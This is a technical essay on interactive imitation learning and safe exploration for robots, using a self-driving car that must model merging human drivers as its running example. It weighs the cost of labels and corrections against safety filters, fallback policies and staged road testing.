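DAgger requires a person to give the right action for every state the robot reaches, which soon becomes tedious. SHIV, a method that Laskey (2018) describes in *On and Off-Policy Deep Imitation Learning for Robotics*, limits labeling to states that are likely to cause trouble, meaning those unlike the states the policy already handles correctly or close to ones it got wrong. Many other methods collect a label when the policy's confidence is low. This works less well when the policy keeps changing, because the policy can assign high confidence to wrong actions in states unlike any in its data.

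In a driving simulator, SHIV performed about as well as DAgger with 71% fewer labels. A search program supplied these labels, so the result measures the number of queries, not human effort. In a simulated grasping task, a person supplied the labels with a game controller, and SHIV needed 64% fewer on average over eight trials.

How many labels SHIV saves depends on how cautious its setting is. At the most cautious setting in the driving simulator, it requested 4,122 labels, and the finished policy left the track 5.8 times. A less cautious setting reduced the requests to 1,524, and the policy left the track only slightly more often, 6.1 times. With only 521 labels, the policy left the track 13.2 times.

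Collecting fewer labels can take more of a supervisor's time if it means interrupting them more often. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out in *LazyDAgger* that each intervention interrupts the supervisor's other work and causes a delay when control changes hands. Suppose each interruption takes ten seconds and each label one second. A hundred labels collected in one interruption would take 110 seconds, while 36 labels spread over 18 interruptions would take 216.

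SHIV also does not reduce the burden on the people being modelled. The robot has to run its policy to find out which states are unfamiliar, and by then the driver is already in the encounter.

### Labels given after the event

People may also give worse labels when they judge a robot's actions than when they steer it themselves. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, had ten students teach a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more demonstrations and labelled 40 runs of the robot's policy, in two rounds of 20. To label a run, they watched it at half speed and showed with a mouse how the arm should have moved. Some students did the extra demonstrations first and others did the labelling first, so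 that practice would not favour either method. The session took each student about two hours.

After 60 trajectories, policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for those trained with on-policy labels. This was a pilot study with one task and two rounds of labelling. A follow-up test suggests a reason for the gap. The researchers asked five of the students to steer the robot again and then reproduce their own movements in the labelling program. The correlation between their steering and their labels was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extending the arm. People labelling a video can't see the effect of each movement and adjust the next one, as they can when steering.

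The on-policy runs also led the arm into places where a competent policy would never take it, and the students had to work out how to back it out. Labelling these recoveries used up part of the two hours and taught the robot manoeuvres it would not need later.

Laskey and colleagues also compared the two methods in 100 simulated grid worlds, with a program as the teacher. On-policy labels worked better when the policy was a simple linear classifier that could not represent the teacher's behaviour. With deep decision trees, both methods learned equally fast, even when the teacher's labels were often random. However, the simulated robot slipped to a wrong neighbouring square 16% of the time, so the demonstrations already contained many of the deviations and recoveries that ordinary traffic recordings lack.

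Laskey's thesis tests DART, a method that adds small random disturbances to a robot's movements while a person steers it, so that the demonstrations include deviations and the person's corrections. Four people taught a robot to clear a path to a bottle in a crowded cupboard, giving 40 demonstrations for each version of the method. The robot succeeded 49% of the time after ordinary demonstrations, 79% after demonstrations with disturbances, and 72% when the disturbances were stronger. Because the person stays in control throughout, the method can substitute for on-policy labels at little risk when the robot is handling bottles. Disturbing a car's steering near another driver would put that driver at risk.

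When the aim is to model people, label quality matters less because sensors record the driver's reaction. But the data can still come from irrelevant states. If the car's first policy starts to merge, hesitates and pulls back, 200 encounters with it will mostly show how drivers react to hesitation, which will be of little use once the car merges properly.

### Taking over only when needed

In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the supervisor decides when to correct the system. The policy drives until the supervisor sees it getting into danger. The supervisor then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. Only the supervisor's actions during these recoveries are added to the training data. In the original DAgger, control can pass between supervisor and policy at every step, so some of the supervisor's actions have no effect and the steering feels delayed.

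The researchers tested the method on a road with parked cars, which the vehicle had to weave between. They first trained a policy on 10,000 labelled actions from a human driver. Each method then added 2,000 labels in each of five rounds, except that HG-DAgger collected fewer in its last round because the policy no longer needed as many corrections. They also ran the test on a real vehicle:

| Method | Collisions | Road departures |
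|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

These counts come from five arrangements of obstacles, and Kelly and colleagues treat them as a reason for further tests, not as proof.

The vehicle test needed two people, even though its obstacles existed only in software. A safety driver monitored the vehicle at all times, and the person who gave the labels used a separate steering wheel and pedals. The researchers also had to stop whenever pedestrians or other vehicles entered the test area.

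The number of labels understates the supervisor's work. A supervisor who steers for 6 minutes of an hour's drive adds 6 minutes of data but has to watch for the whole hour. The method is also unsuitable where a person cannot recognise danger and react quickly, according to Kelly and colleagues.

A supervisor's intervention can prevent a collision, but it also stops the car's policy just before the reaction of the driver being modelled would have been most informative. The recording then shows how she responds to the supervisor's driving. A dynamics model can still learn from this, but the engineers don't find out whether she would have braked if the policy had stayed in control. If supervisors always step in before the closest merges, those merges will be missing from the data however many rounds of collection the engineers run.

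### When corrections address the wrong problem

Live corrections are wasted if they don't address the cause of the model's errors. Many robot policies carry out several actions before they process a new camera image. A common explanation is that making fewer decisions gives errors fewer chances to compound. If this were the main reason, corrections should help most when the robot processes a new image after every action, and they should remove the need for long sequences of actions between images.

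Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested this with a simulated robot that attaches a leg to a table. They started with policies trained on 200 demonstrations and ran three rounds of HG-DAgger. In each round, they recorded failed attempts, marked by hand the moment the expert should have stepped in, reset the simulation to that moment and collected a correction. Each round added 40 corrections. They did this separately for five settings of how long the robot acts before taking a new observation, so each expert's policies required 600 corrections. They tested more settings in other experiments but limited this one to five because of the manual work.

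The corrections had less effect on how often the robot should look than the compounding-error explanation predicts. The best frequency rose slightly when the expert's actions depended only on what the robot could see. It did not noticeably change when the expert also relied on hidden memory, for example by pausing for a number of steps chosen in advance. The corrections did fix ordinary mistakes, such as missed insertions.

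Corrections from the same expert did not stop the robot from repeatedly lining up the table leg without inserting it. The corrections depended on how long the robot had been aligning the leg, which the policy could not tell from its two latest images. Giving the policy a longer history worked better. With enough history, the best policies took in new images after every one or two actions.

A driver model has the same fault if its input leaves out how long an impatient driver has been waiting, and more live encounters will not correct it. Engineers can first try giving the model a longer history from existing recordings, which places no burden on drivers.

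### Hours, corrections and resets

Zeng and colleagues also report the demonstration data they used for two tasks on real robots. People steered the robot through 516 demonstrations of tipping a single pill out of a bottle, which took 1.34 hours in total, or about 9 seconds each. The 540 demonstrations of sliding a paper slip into a small bag took 5.24 hours, or about 35 seconds each. The number of demonstrations or corrections is a poor measure of effort unless researchers also report how long each one takes.

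Larger systems still need people to do this work. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) describes a robot policy that learned to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes from a mix of its own attempts and human corrections. This training roughly halved its failures and more than doubled its speed on some of the harder tasks. People still had to judge whether attempts had succeeded, intervene when the robot went wrong and reset the scene. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts the same training method to humanoid robots in shops, where an operator steps in only to correct erratic or failing behaviour.

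Data collected beforehand can replace some of the corrections. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, reports that adding data from its partner Weave to the initial training halved the number of interventions per load of laundry. The company is reporting on its own product and doesn't say how long the interventions lasted, but fewer interventions still mean fewer interruptions.

### A worked example with drivers

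None of these figures is the cost of an encounter with a modelled person, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose a recorded encounter between two drivers costs 1 unit to obtain and process. A live encounter with the robot car costs 20 units, mostly for the vehicle and its safety driver. Engineers run three rounds of 200 live encounters and refit the model after each round. The other driver has to brake hard in 5% of encounters in the first round, 2% in the second and 1% in the third, and each instance of hard braking costs 200 units.

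| Round | Running costs | Hard-braking events | Cost of events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 10 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4 | 800 | 4,800 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 2 | 400 | 4,400 |
| All | 12,000 | 16 | 3,200 | 15,200 |

The first round accounts for 10 of the 16 events. A company that counted only its own spending would put the cost at 12,000 units and leave out the 3,200 that other drivers bear.

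The average live encounter costs about 25 units, so the same money would buy 15,200 recordings instead of 600 live encounters. Which is the better purchase depends on how many of them show what the engineers need to know. Let $p$ be the share of close merges among the recordings and $q$ their share among the live encounters. A recorded close merge then costs $1/p$ units and a live one about $25.3/q$, so live data are cheaper when

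$$\frac{q}{p} > 25.3 .$$

The left side is the coverage ratio for close merges, provided that close merges have the same mix of states and actions in both sources. In the earlier example, close merges made up 0.1% of recordings and half of the new policy's driving, so the ratio is 500. A recorded close merge then costs 1,000 units and a live one about 51. If close merges made up 10% of the recordings, a recorded one would cost 10 units, and buying recordings would be the better choice.

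A higher cost per hard-braking event can also reverse the choice. At a ratio of 500, live data remain cheaper until each event costs about 18,000 units, or 90 times the assumed figure. Ordinary hard braking may never be that costly, but a serious injury could be, and many people would object to weighing an injury against the price of recordings at all.

The usefulness of live data also depends on the model. With a self-confirming model, $q$ can be zero, in which case live data is useless for this purpose. A good theory-of-mind model may need only recordings of mild interactions, though these are less useful if drivers treat a robot car differently from a human-driven one.

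Engineers can also change the size of the rounds. If 50 encounters in the first round improved the model as much as 200 did, they could run rounds of 50, 200 and 350 and expect about 10 hard-braking events instead of 16 over the same 600 encounters. The reduction disappears if 50 encounters are too few to correct the model, because the larger second round would then start with a policy that is still poor.

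### Data that age

These sums treat all 600 encounters as equally useful, but the oldest become less useful if people change their behaviour as they get used to the system.

These studies concern people who share control with a machine. Kelly and colleagues cite earlier research in which people changed how they steered over time when control kept switching, and pilots overcorrected when they sensed that they had less control. Their own simulation may show a similar effect. Under DAgger, the human driver's action took effect in 85% of steps in the first round and about 44% by the fifth. The policy's performance became unstable in the later rounds. The researchers suspect that the apparent delay in the controls had made the driver's labels worse, but they did not test this explanation separately.

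People who give labels this way feel the machine through the steering wheel, while a driver in the next lane only sees what it does. That driver may learn more slowly or learn something different. None of these experiments followed the people being modelled over repeated encounters, so we can't estimate from them how quickly such data become outdated.

Suppose drivers let the robot car in 80% of the time in the first round, 65% in the second and 50% in the third, because they have learned that it gives way. A model fitted to all 600 encounters predicts 65%, which is 15 percentage points above the current rate. A model fitted only to the last 200 is right on average, with a typical sampling error of 3.5 points. But if only the last round still describes the drivers, the engineers have spent 15,200 units on 200 usable encounters, or 76 units each.

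It is sometimes better to keep old data. If the drivers' willingness had fallen only from 52% to 50%, the larger sample would give the better estimate, because the change would be smaller than the last round's sampling error.

Engineers can test whether people's behavior changes with repeated exposure to the car by keeping one policy fixed and comparing people who have met the car many times with people meeting it for the first time. If both groups behave alike, the early data are probably still good. An experiment that recruits new participants for every round cannot make this comparison because it records only first reactions. If the groups differ, the model needs each driver's number of past encounters as an input, which the car usually can't detect on a public road.

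## Safety while the model is still poor

In the worked example, which uses invented figures, most of the hard braking happened in the first round. There is good reason to expect the same in practice, because the first policy derived from the recordings departs furthest from the data used to fit its model. For each later policy, the model can also be fitted to data from encounters with earlier policies.

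Model exploitation adds to the risk. Suppose a planner compares 100 possible merges that would all leave the same true gap, and the model's predictions of the gap have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 metres. If the planner picks the merge with the largest predicted gap, it will overestimate that gap by about 5 metres on average. If new data reduce the standard deviation to 0.5 metres, the overestimate falls to about 1.25 metres.

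Engineers therefore need protection before they have a good model, but nobody can certify a policy as safe without any prior knowledge (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The main protections differ in where that knowledge comes from and in what happens when it is wrong.

### A cautious policy to fall back on

Engineers can fit a policy to demonstrations by careful drivers, who wait for other cars to pass. A car that only follows this policy is fairly safe, but it learns nothing about merging ahead of them. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) let a new policy act as long as the cautious one could still take over with acceptable risk.

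Here "cost" is a number that counts unwanted events, and $d$ is the budget for one run. Before each action $a_t$, the method checks whether

$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t)<d .$$

The first term is the cost so far, and $Q$ is the predicted cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. The prediction includes a penalty wherever several neural networks, trained on the same data, disagree about what will happen. For example, suppose the budget is 10 and the car has already used 3. If the networks predict a further cost of 4 and the penalty is 2, the total is 9 and the new policy may act. With a penalty of 4 the total is 11, so the cautious policy takes over. (This ignores the discount $\gamma$.)

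The new policy trains in the learned model. A simulated run ends as soon as the cautious policy would have to take over, and the run's total reward includes a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would still earn. This rewards the new policy for finding manoeuvres that do not require the cautious policy to take over.

The researchers tested the method on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cautious policy came from a physics simulator. Over five training runs, the car roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward and stayed within its safety limit throughout. In a separate simulated task, they derived the cautious policy from 2 million recorded transitions.

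The guarantee requires a cautious policy that keeps within the budget under every model that is plausible at the start. Such a policy is easier to find when the model describes tyres than when it describes another driver. Waiting is safe while the merging car is still in its own lane, but once it is halfway across the lane marking, how safe it is to back out depends on what the other driver does. The budget also limits only the expected cost of a run. If a collision has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01, a policy that collides in just under 1% of runs complies.

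### Handing over when the learner is unsure

Other methods rely on a supervisor who can take over. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, which trains a second network to predict when the first network's steering will differ too much from a reference driver's. When this second network predicts a large difference, the reference driver takes control.

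In a racing simulator, a network trained only on recordings drove poorly on its own but perfectly with these handovers. The reference driver was in control 7.11% of the time on empty tracks and 10.81% of the time in traffic, and these shares fell with further rounds of training. However, the reference driver was a program that knew the exact positions and speeds of the other cars and could take over instantly, whereas a person needs warning. The researchers also trained a version that predicts the difference one second ahead, and they reported a similar trend.

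A learner may, by chance, choose an action close to the expert's in a state unlike those in its training data. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) therefore adds a second condition. The learner is a group of networks, and it may act only if the networks' average action is close to the expert's and their individual actions are similar to one another. When the two conditions were tested separately on a simulated pendulum, the first let the learner act in scattered and often dangerous states, while the second kept it near states in its training data. On a simulated running robot, the second condition also produced a better learner for the same loss in performance during training.

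A practical drawback of this protection is that the expert has to supply an action at every step, as *CubeDAgger* (2025) notes. Engineers must also choose how much disagreement to tolerate, which Kelly and colleagues described as an open problem.

The more serious difficulty is the assumption that familiar states are safe. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that it fails where an expert must often pass close to danger. Merging in dense traffic is such a case. A model trained on many tight merges may be confident in states where a small error causes a collision. Networks trained on the same recordings can also share a mistake, such as predicting that a driver will ignore the merging car, and their agreement is then no evidence that the prediction is right.

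### Filters that allow for the worst response

A safety filter checks each action the policy selects and changes it if it could lead to harm. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021), the filter receives the current state and the desired control input, then either passes the input on or modifies it. The filter has to look ahead because an action that breaks no rule now can lead to a state in which a crash is unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this problem as central to safety-critical control.

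Suppose the merging car and the driver behind it travel at the same speed. The car needs 2 seconds to complete the merge or back out, and the filter must keep at least 3 metres between them. If the driver can accelerate at up to $a$ metres per second squared, she may close the gap by $\tfrac12 a\cdot 2^2 = 2a$ metres in that time. The filter therefore allows the merge only if the starting gap $g$ satisfies

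$$g\;\ge\;3+2a .$$

With $a = 3$, the gap must be at least 9 metres, so the filter blocks a merge 8 metres ahead of her. With $a = 1$, 5 metres is enough.

If the safety filter is designed for the largest acceleration a human driver's car is capable of, the driver is unlikely to do something it doesn't cover. But guarding against worst-case human decisions may make robots overly conservative, according to *Safety with Agency* (2025). One remedy is for the planner to account for the risk that an unlikely human action will trigger an emergency manoeuvre, as in *SHARP* (2021). In simulated driving examples with recorded human trajectories, this planner performed better than one that ignored future interventions by the filter.

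Another remedy is to consider only the human responses that are plausible under a prediction model, given the robot's plan. Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024) tested this in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, using a simulation in which a robot arm and a human arm reach for objects on the same tabletop. The simulated person may switch to another object if the robot goes for the same type. The table shows the results of 1,000 trials per method.

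| Responses the robot allows for | Collisions | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no safety method) | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Any physically possible response | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Plausible responses, ignoring the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| Plausible responses, given the robot's plan | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

Predicting how the person would respond to the robot's plan cut the average time by about a quarter compared with the worst-case method. The collision rate was half a percentage point higher, which could be chance. However, the prediction model had learned from data generated by the same kind of simulated person. With real people, the filter would depend on a model that is poor in the first rounds, when protection matters most. A worst-case filter doesn't depend on that model, but it needs a correct limit on what people can do.

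### Exploring around a simulated person

A filter keeps the robot away from some states, so it may also affect what the robot learns. Pandya and Liu (2022) measured this effect in *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction*. In their simulation, a robot and a person move about a plane towards separate goals. The person is a formula that pulls them towards their goal and pushes them away from the robot:

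$$u_H=-K_1(x_H-x_G)+\frac{\gamma}{d^2}K_2(x_H-x_R).$$

Here $x_H$, $x_G$ and $x_R$ describe the person, the person's goal and the robot, and $d$ is the distance between the person and the robot. $K_1$ and $K_2$ are fixed. The number $\gamma$ sets how strongly the person reacts to the robot, and is not a discount factor here.

The robot updates its model of the person at every step and estimates how uncertain the model's parameters are. The researchers compared three ways of choosing its movements. A risk-seeking robot goes where this uncertainty is greatest in order to reduce it later, a risk-averse robot keeps it low from the start, and a risk-neutral robot heads for its goal. A safety filter then replaces the desired control with the closest one that should keep the required distance, allowing for prediction errors of up to three standard deviations. If the uncertainty estimate is correct,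 this covers 99.7% of the person's behaviour.

The table shows how often the filter intervened in 100 steps, averaged over ten starting positions:

| What the robot has to learn | Risk-seeking | Risk-neutral | Risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the person moves by themselves | 4.6 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| How the person reacts to the robot | 19.7 | 6.3 | 0.9 |
| Both | 13.2 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Both, with a neural network | 7.2 | 4.2 | 4.6 |

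When the robot knew how the person reacted to it and only had to learn how they moved on their own, its strategy made almost no difference to what it learned. When it had to learn their reactions, the risk-averse robot moved away and soon predicted the person accurately, because it hardly affected them from a distance. But its model did badly on new encounters in which the robot headed for its goal. The risk-seeking robot stayed close and learned a model that worked better in those encounters, but it required about 20 interventions in 100 steps.

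For the neural-network test, the researchers trained a four-layer network on simulated people with $\gamma = 50$. They then paired the robot with a person whose $\gamma$ was 30 and let it adjust only the network's last layer. Risk-seeking exploration again gave the best model for new encounters. But the errors in new encounters rose slightly over time, probably because adapting to the current encounter overwrote some of the network's earlier training.

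The filter made the risk-seeking robot's model worse when $\gamma$ was 30, because the person hardly reacted to a robot outside the required distance. When $\gamma$ was 70, the person also reacted to a robot farther away, and the filter no longer had a significant effect on the learned model. A filter therefore does little harm to learning if people visibly react to the robot at a safe distance. The study did not involve real people, so it does not estimate the distance at which they would react.

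### Safety in every plausible model

Vignola and colleagues use uncertainty to decide both what is safe and when to explore. They draw a set of sample models $f^1,\dots,f^M$ that represent what the true dynamics might be. Before each run they choose the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi,\bar f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi,f^m)\le d-\Delta\ \text{ for every } m,\quad J_s(\pi,\bar f)\ge d_\sigma .$$

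The policy earns as much reward $J_r$ as possible in the average model $\bar f$, but its cost $J_c$ must stay within the budget in every sample. The margin $\Delta$ allows for the difference between the true dynamics and the closest sample. The last condition requires the policy to visit states where the model is uncertain, so that the total uncertainty $J_s$ is at least $d_\sigma$. If the most rewarding policy already does this, the condition has no effect.

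Averaging can hide a dangerous possibility. Suppose four sample models predict that the driver will brake at 1 metre per second squared, and a fifth predicts that she will accelerate at 3. The average prediction is gentle braking, so a filter that uses the average allows the merge into the eight-metre gap. A filter that checks every sample blocks the merge, because it would need a gap of 9 metres if the fifth model were right.

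The safety guarantee holds with high probability if at least one sample is close to the truth. If each sample has a 1% chance of being close enough, it takes 459 samples to be 99% sure of having one. In practice, far fewer were enough.

In two simulated balancing tasks, the method kept within the cost limit throughout training, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it in both. The researchers also tested the method on a real remote-controlled race car, starting from a model fitted to recorded drives. The car had to get past tyres, and the cost was the kinetic energy it lost by hitting them. In three training runs, the method improved on the initial policy's reward and stayed safe, whereas checking only the average model led to higher costs. These results are encouraging, but the race car used neural networks, while the proof covers a different type of model, and tyres,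 unlike people, do not react when approached.

### When protection removes the data

This method stops learning when no policy that passes the safety check would visit enough uncertain states. The model may still be very uncertain about states that only policies failing the check would visit. For the merging car, these could include every close merge.

Suppose no driver would accelerate by more than 0.5 metres per second squared when the car pulls in. The rule $g \ge 3+2a$ would then allow gaps down to 4 metres, but the filter uses $a = 3$ and blocks anything below 9 metres. A thousand merges at longer gaps show only how drivers react at those gaps, so they don't justify lowering $a$ unless engineers assume that drivers react at 8 metres much as they do at 9. Unlike in the experiment by Swamy and colleagues, a correct model of the driver would not help, because the filter would still block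 the merge.

More generally, safe learning may miss the best policy because the set of safe policies can fall into separate regions. A system that runs only safe policies can't discover a region cut off from the one where it starts, according to *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025). Vignola and colleagues therefore promise only a policy that is near-optimal among those connected to the starting policy by a continuous path of safe policies.

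Whether the merging car has such a path depends on the policies in between. If engineers gradually move the car's target position from behind the driver to ahead of her, some intermediate policies will steer it into the side of her car. If they instead start with merges far ahead of her and gradually shorten the gap, every step may be safe.

### Shortening the gap step by step

These small steps are graded probes. Suppose the car has merged many times at a gap of 12 metres, and no driver accelerated by more than 0.5 metres per second squared. Engineers also assume that this limit rises by at most 0.25 for every metre by which the gap shrinks. The rule for the filter becomes

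$$g\;\ge\;3+2\,\big(0.5+0.25\,(12-g)\big),$$

which allows gaps down to about 6.7 metres. If drivers react just as mildly at 7 metres, the same calculation allows gaps down to 5 metres. The car reaches the close merges without ever taking a step that the data and the assumption do not support.

The assumption may be wrong. Some drivers might accelerate at 3 metres per second squared as soon as the gap falls below 8 metres, to keep the car out. A probe at 7 metres would then leave only 1 metre between the cars. Smaller steps are safer, since a probe at 7.9 metres would leave 1.9 metres, but they take more encounters. Engineers also need many encounters at each gap to notice rare reactions. If they see no stronger reaction in a hundred encounters, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than 3% of drivers would react more strongly.

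A car can also probe within a single encounter by drifting towards the lane marking and watching whether the other driver slows down. If she holds her speed, the car can still withdraw. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) presents a way to plan such movements by weighing immediate performance against what they reveal about a person's future behaviour. But a driver who ignores a drift might have yielded to a clear merge, so a small drift can also make the model too pessimistic about whether she will yield.

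### Borrowing the missing data

Using recordings of people who already merge closely, for instance in dense city traffic, adds no new risk. The recordings could show early on whether 3 metres per second squared is a realistic limit or too high. Their weakness is that the people in them react to other people rather than to robots. The human model in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026), for example, learned from recordings of pedestrians that contain no robot actions, although the paper's theory allows for a model that accounts for such actions.

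Tests with consenting participants can check whether people react to a robot in the same way. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* (2018) describes such tests for two vehicles that have to swap lanes. The researchers first had a person steer a virtual car with a joystick, so that no collision could hurt anybody, and gave the robot car the virtual car's exact position. They then replaced the virtual car with a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car, which the robot car had to track with its own laser sensors, and reduced the average speed from about 28 to 8 metres per second.

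Tests like these can expose participants to merges that would be unacceptable on a public road. But someone driving with a joystick can't be hurt in a crash, isn't in a hurry to get anywhere, and knows that the other car is part of an experiment, so she may hold her speed where she would brake on the road. Such tests can show that drivers treat a robot car differently, but they are less reliable for measuring how often real drivers will yield to it.

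These sources work best together. Recordings can supply the initial limit on drivers' reactions, tests with participants can check it against the robot car, and graded probes can correct it on the road. The last step still carries some risk to drivers who never agreed to take part.

### Stages on the road and their records

Engineers can also limit people's exposure to a poor model by testing in stages. They might replay recordings, then drive with a safety driver, and finally release a few cars on selected roads. Replay can reveal errors in perception and prediction, but the recorded drivers do not react to the car. Supervised driving shows how other drivers react, except when the safety driver steps in first. In a limited release, no safety driver steps in, but using only a few cars and roads limits how many people a bad policy can affect.

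Engineers need a lot of driving data to decide when to move on. If 200 merges pass without a collision, they can be 95% confident only that the collision rate is below about 1.5%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 merges without a collision. They would also have to keep the policy fixed throughout, because every refit produces a new policy that has been tested on fewer merges. This conflicts with on-policy learning, which calls for frequent refits.

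It is hard to tell whether a self-driving car's model has improved from public road-test records that give only distances, collisions and takeovers by safety drivers. Suppose one version of the car attempts 100 close merges in 1,000 kilometres and the safety driver takes over in 5 of them. The next version attempts 20 over the same distance, with 2 takeovers. Takeovers per kilometre have fallen by 60% because the car attempts fewer close merges, but the share of merges that need a takeover has doubled from 5% to 10%. Its model of other drivers may be no better than before.

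Fewer takeovers could also result from easier roads or more tolerant safety drivers. To separate these explanations, a record would have to include the software version, every attempted merge, every intervention by the filter, the model's prediction before each merge, and what the driver then did.
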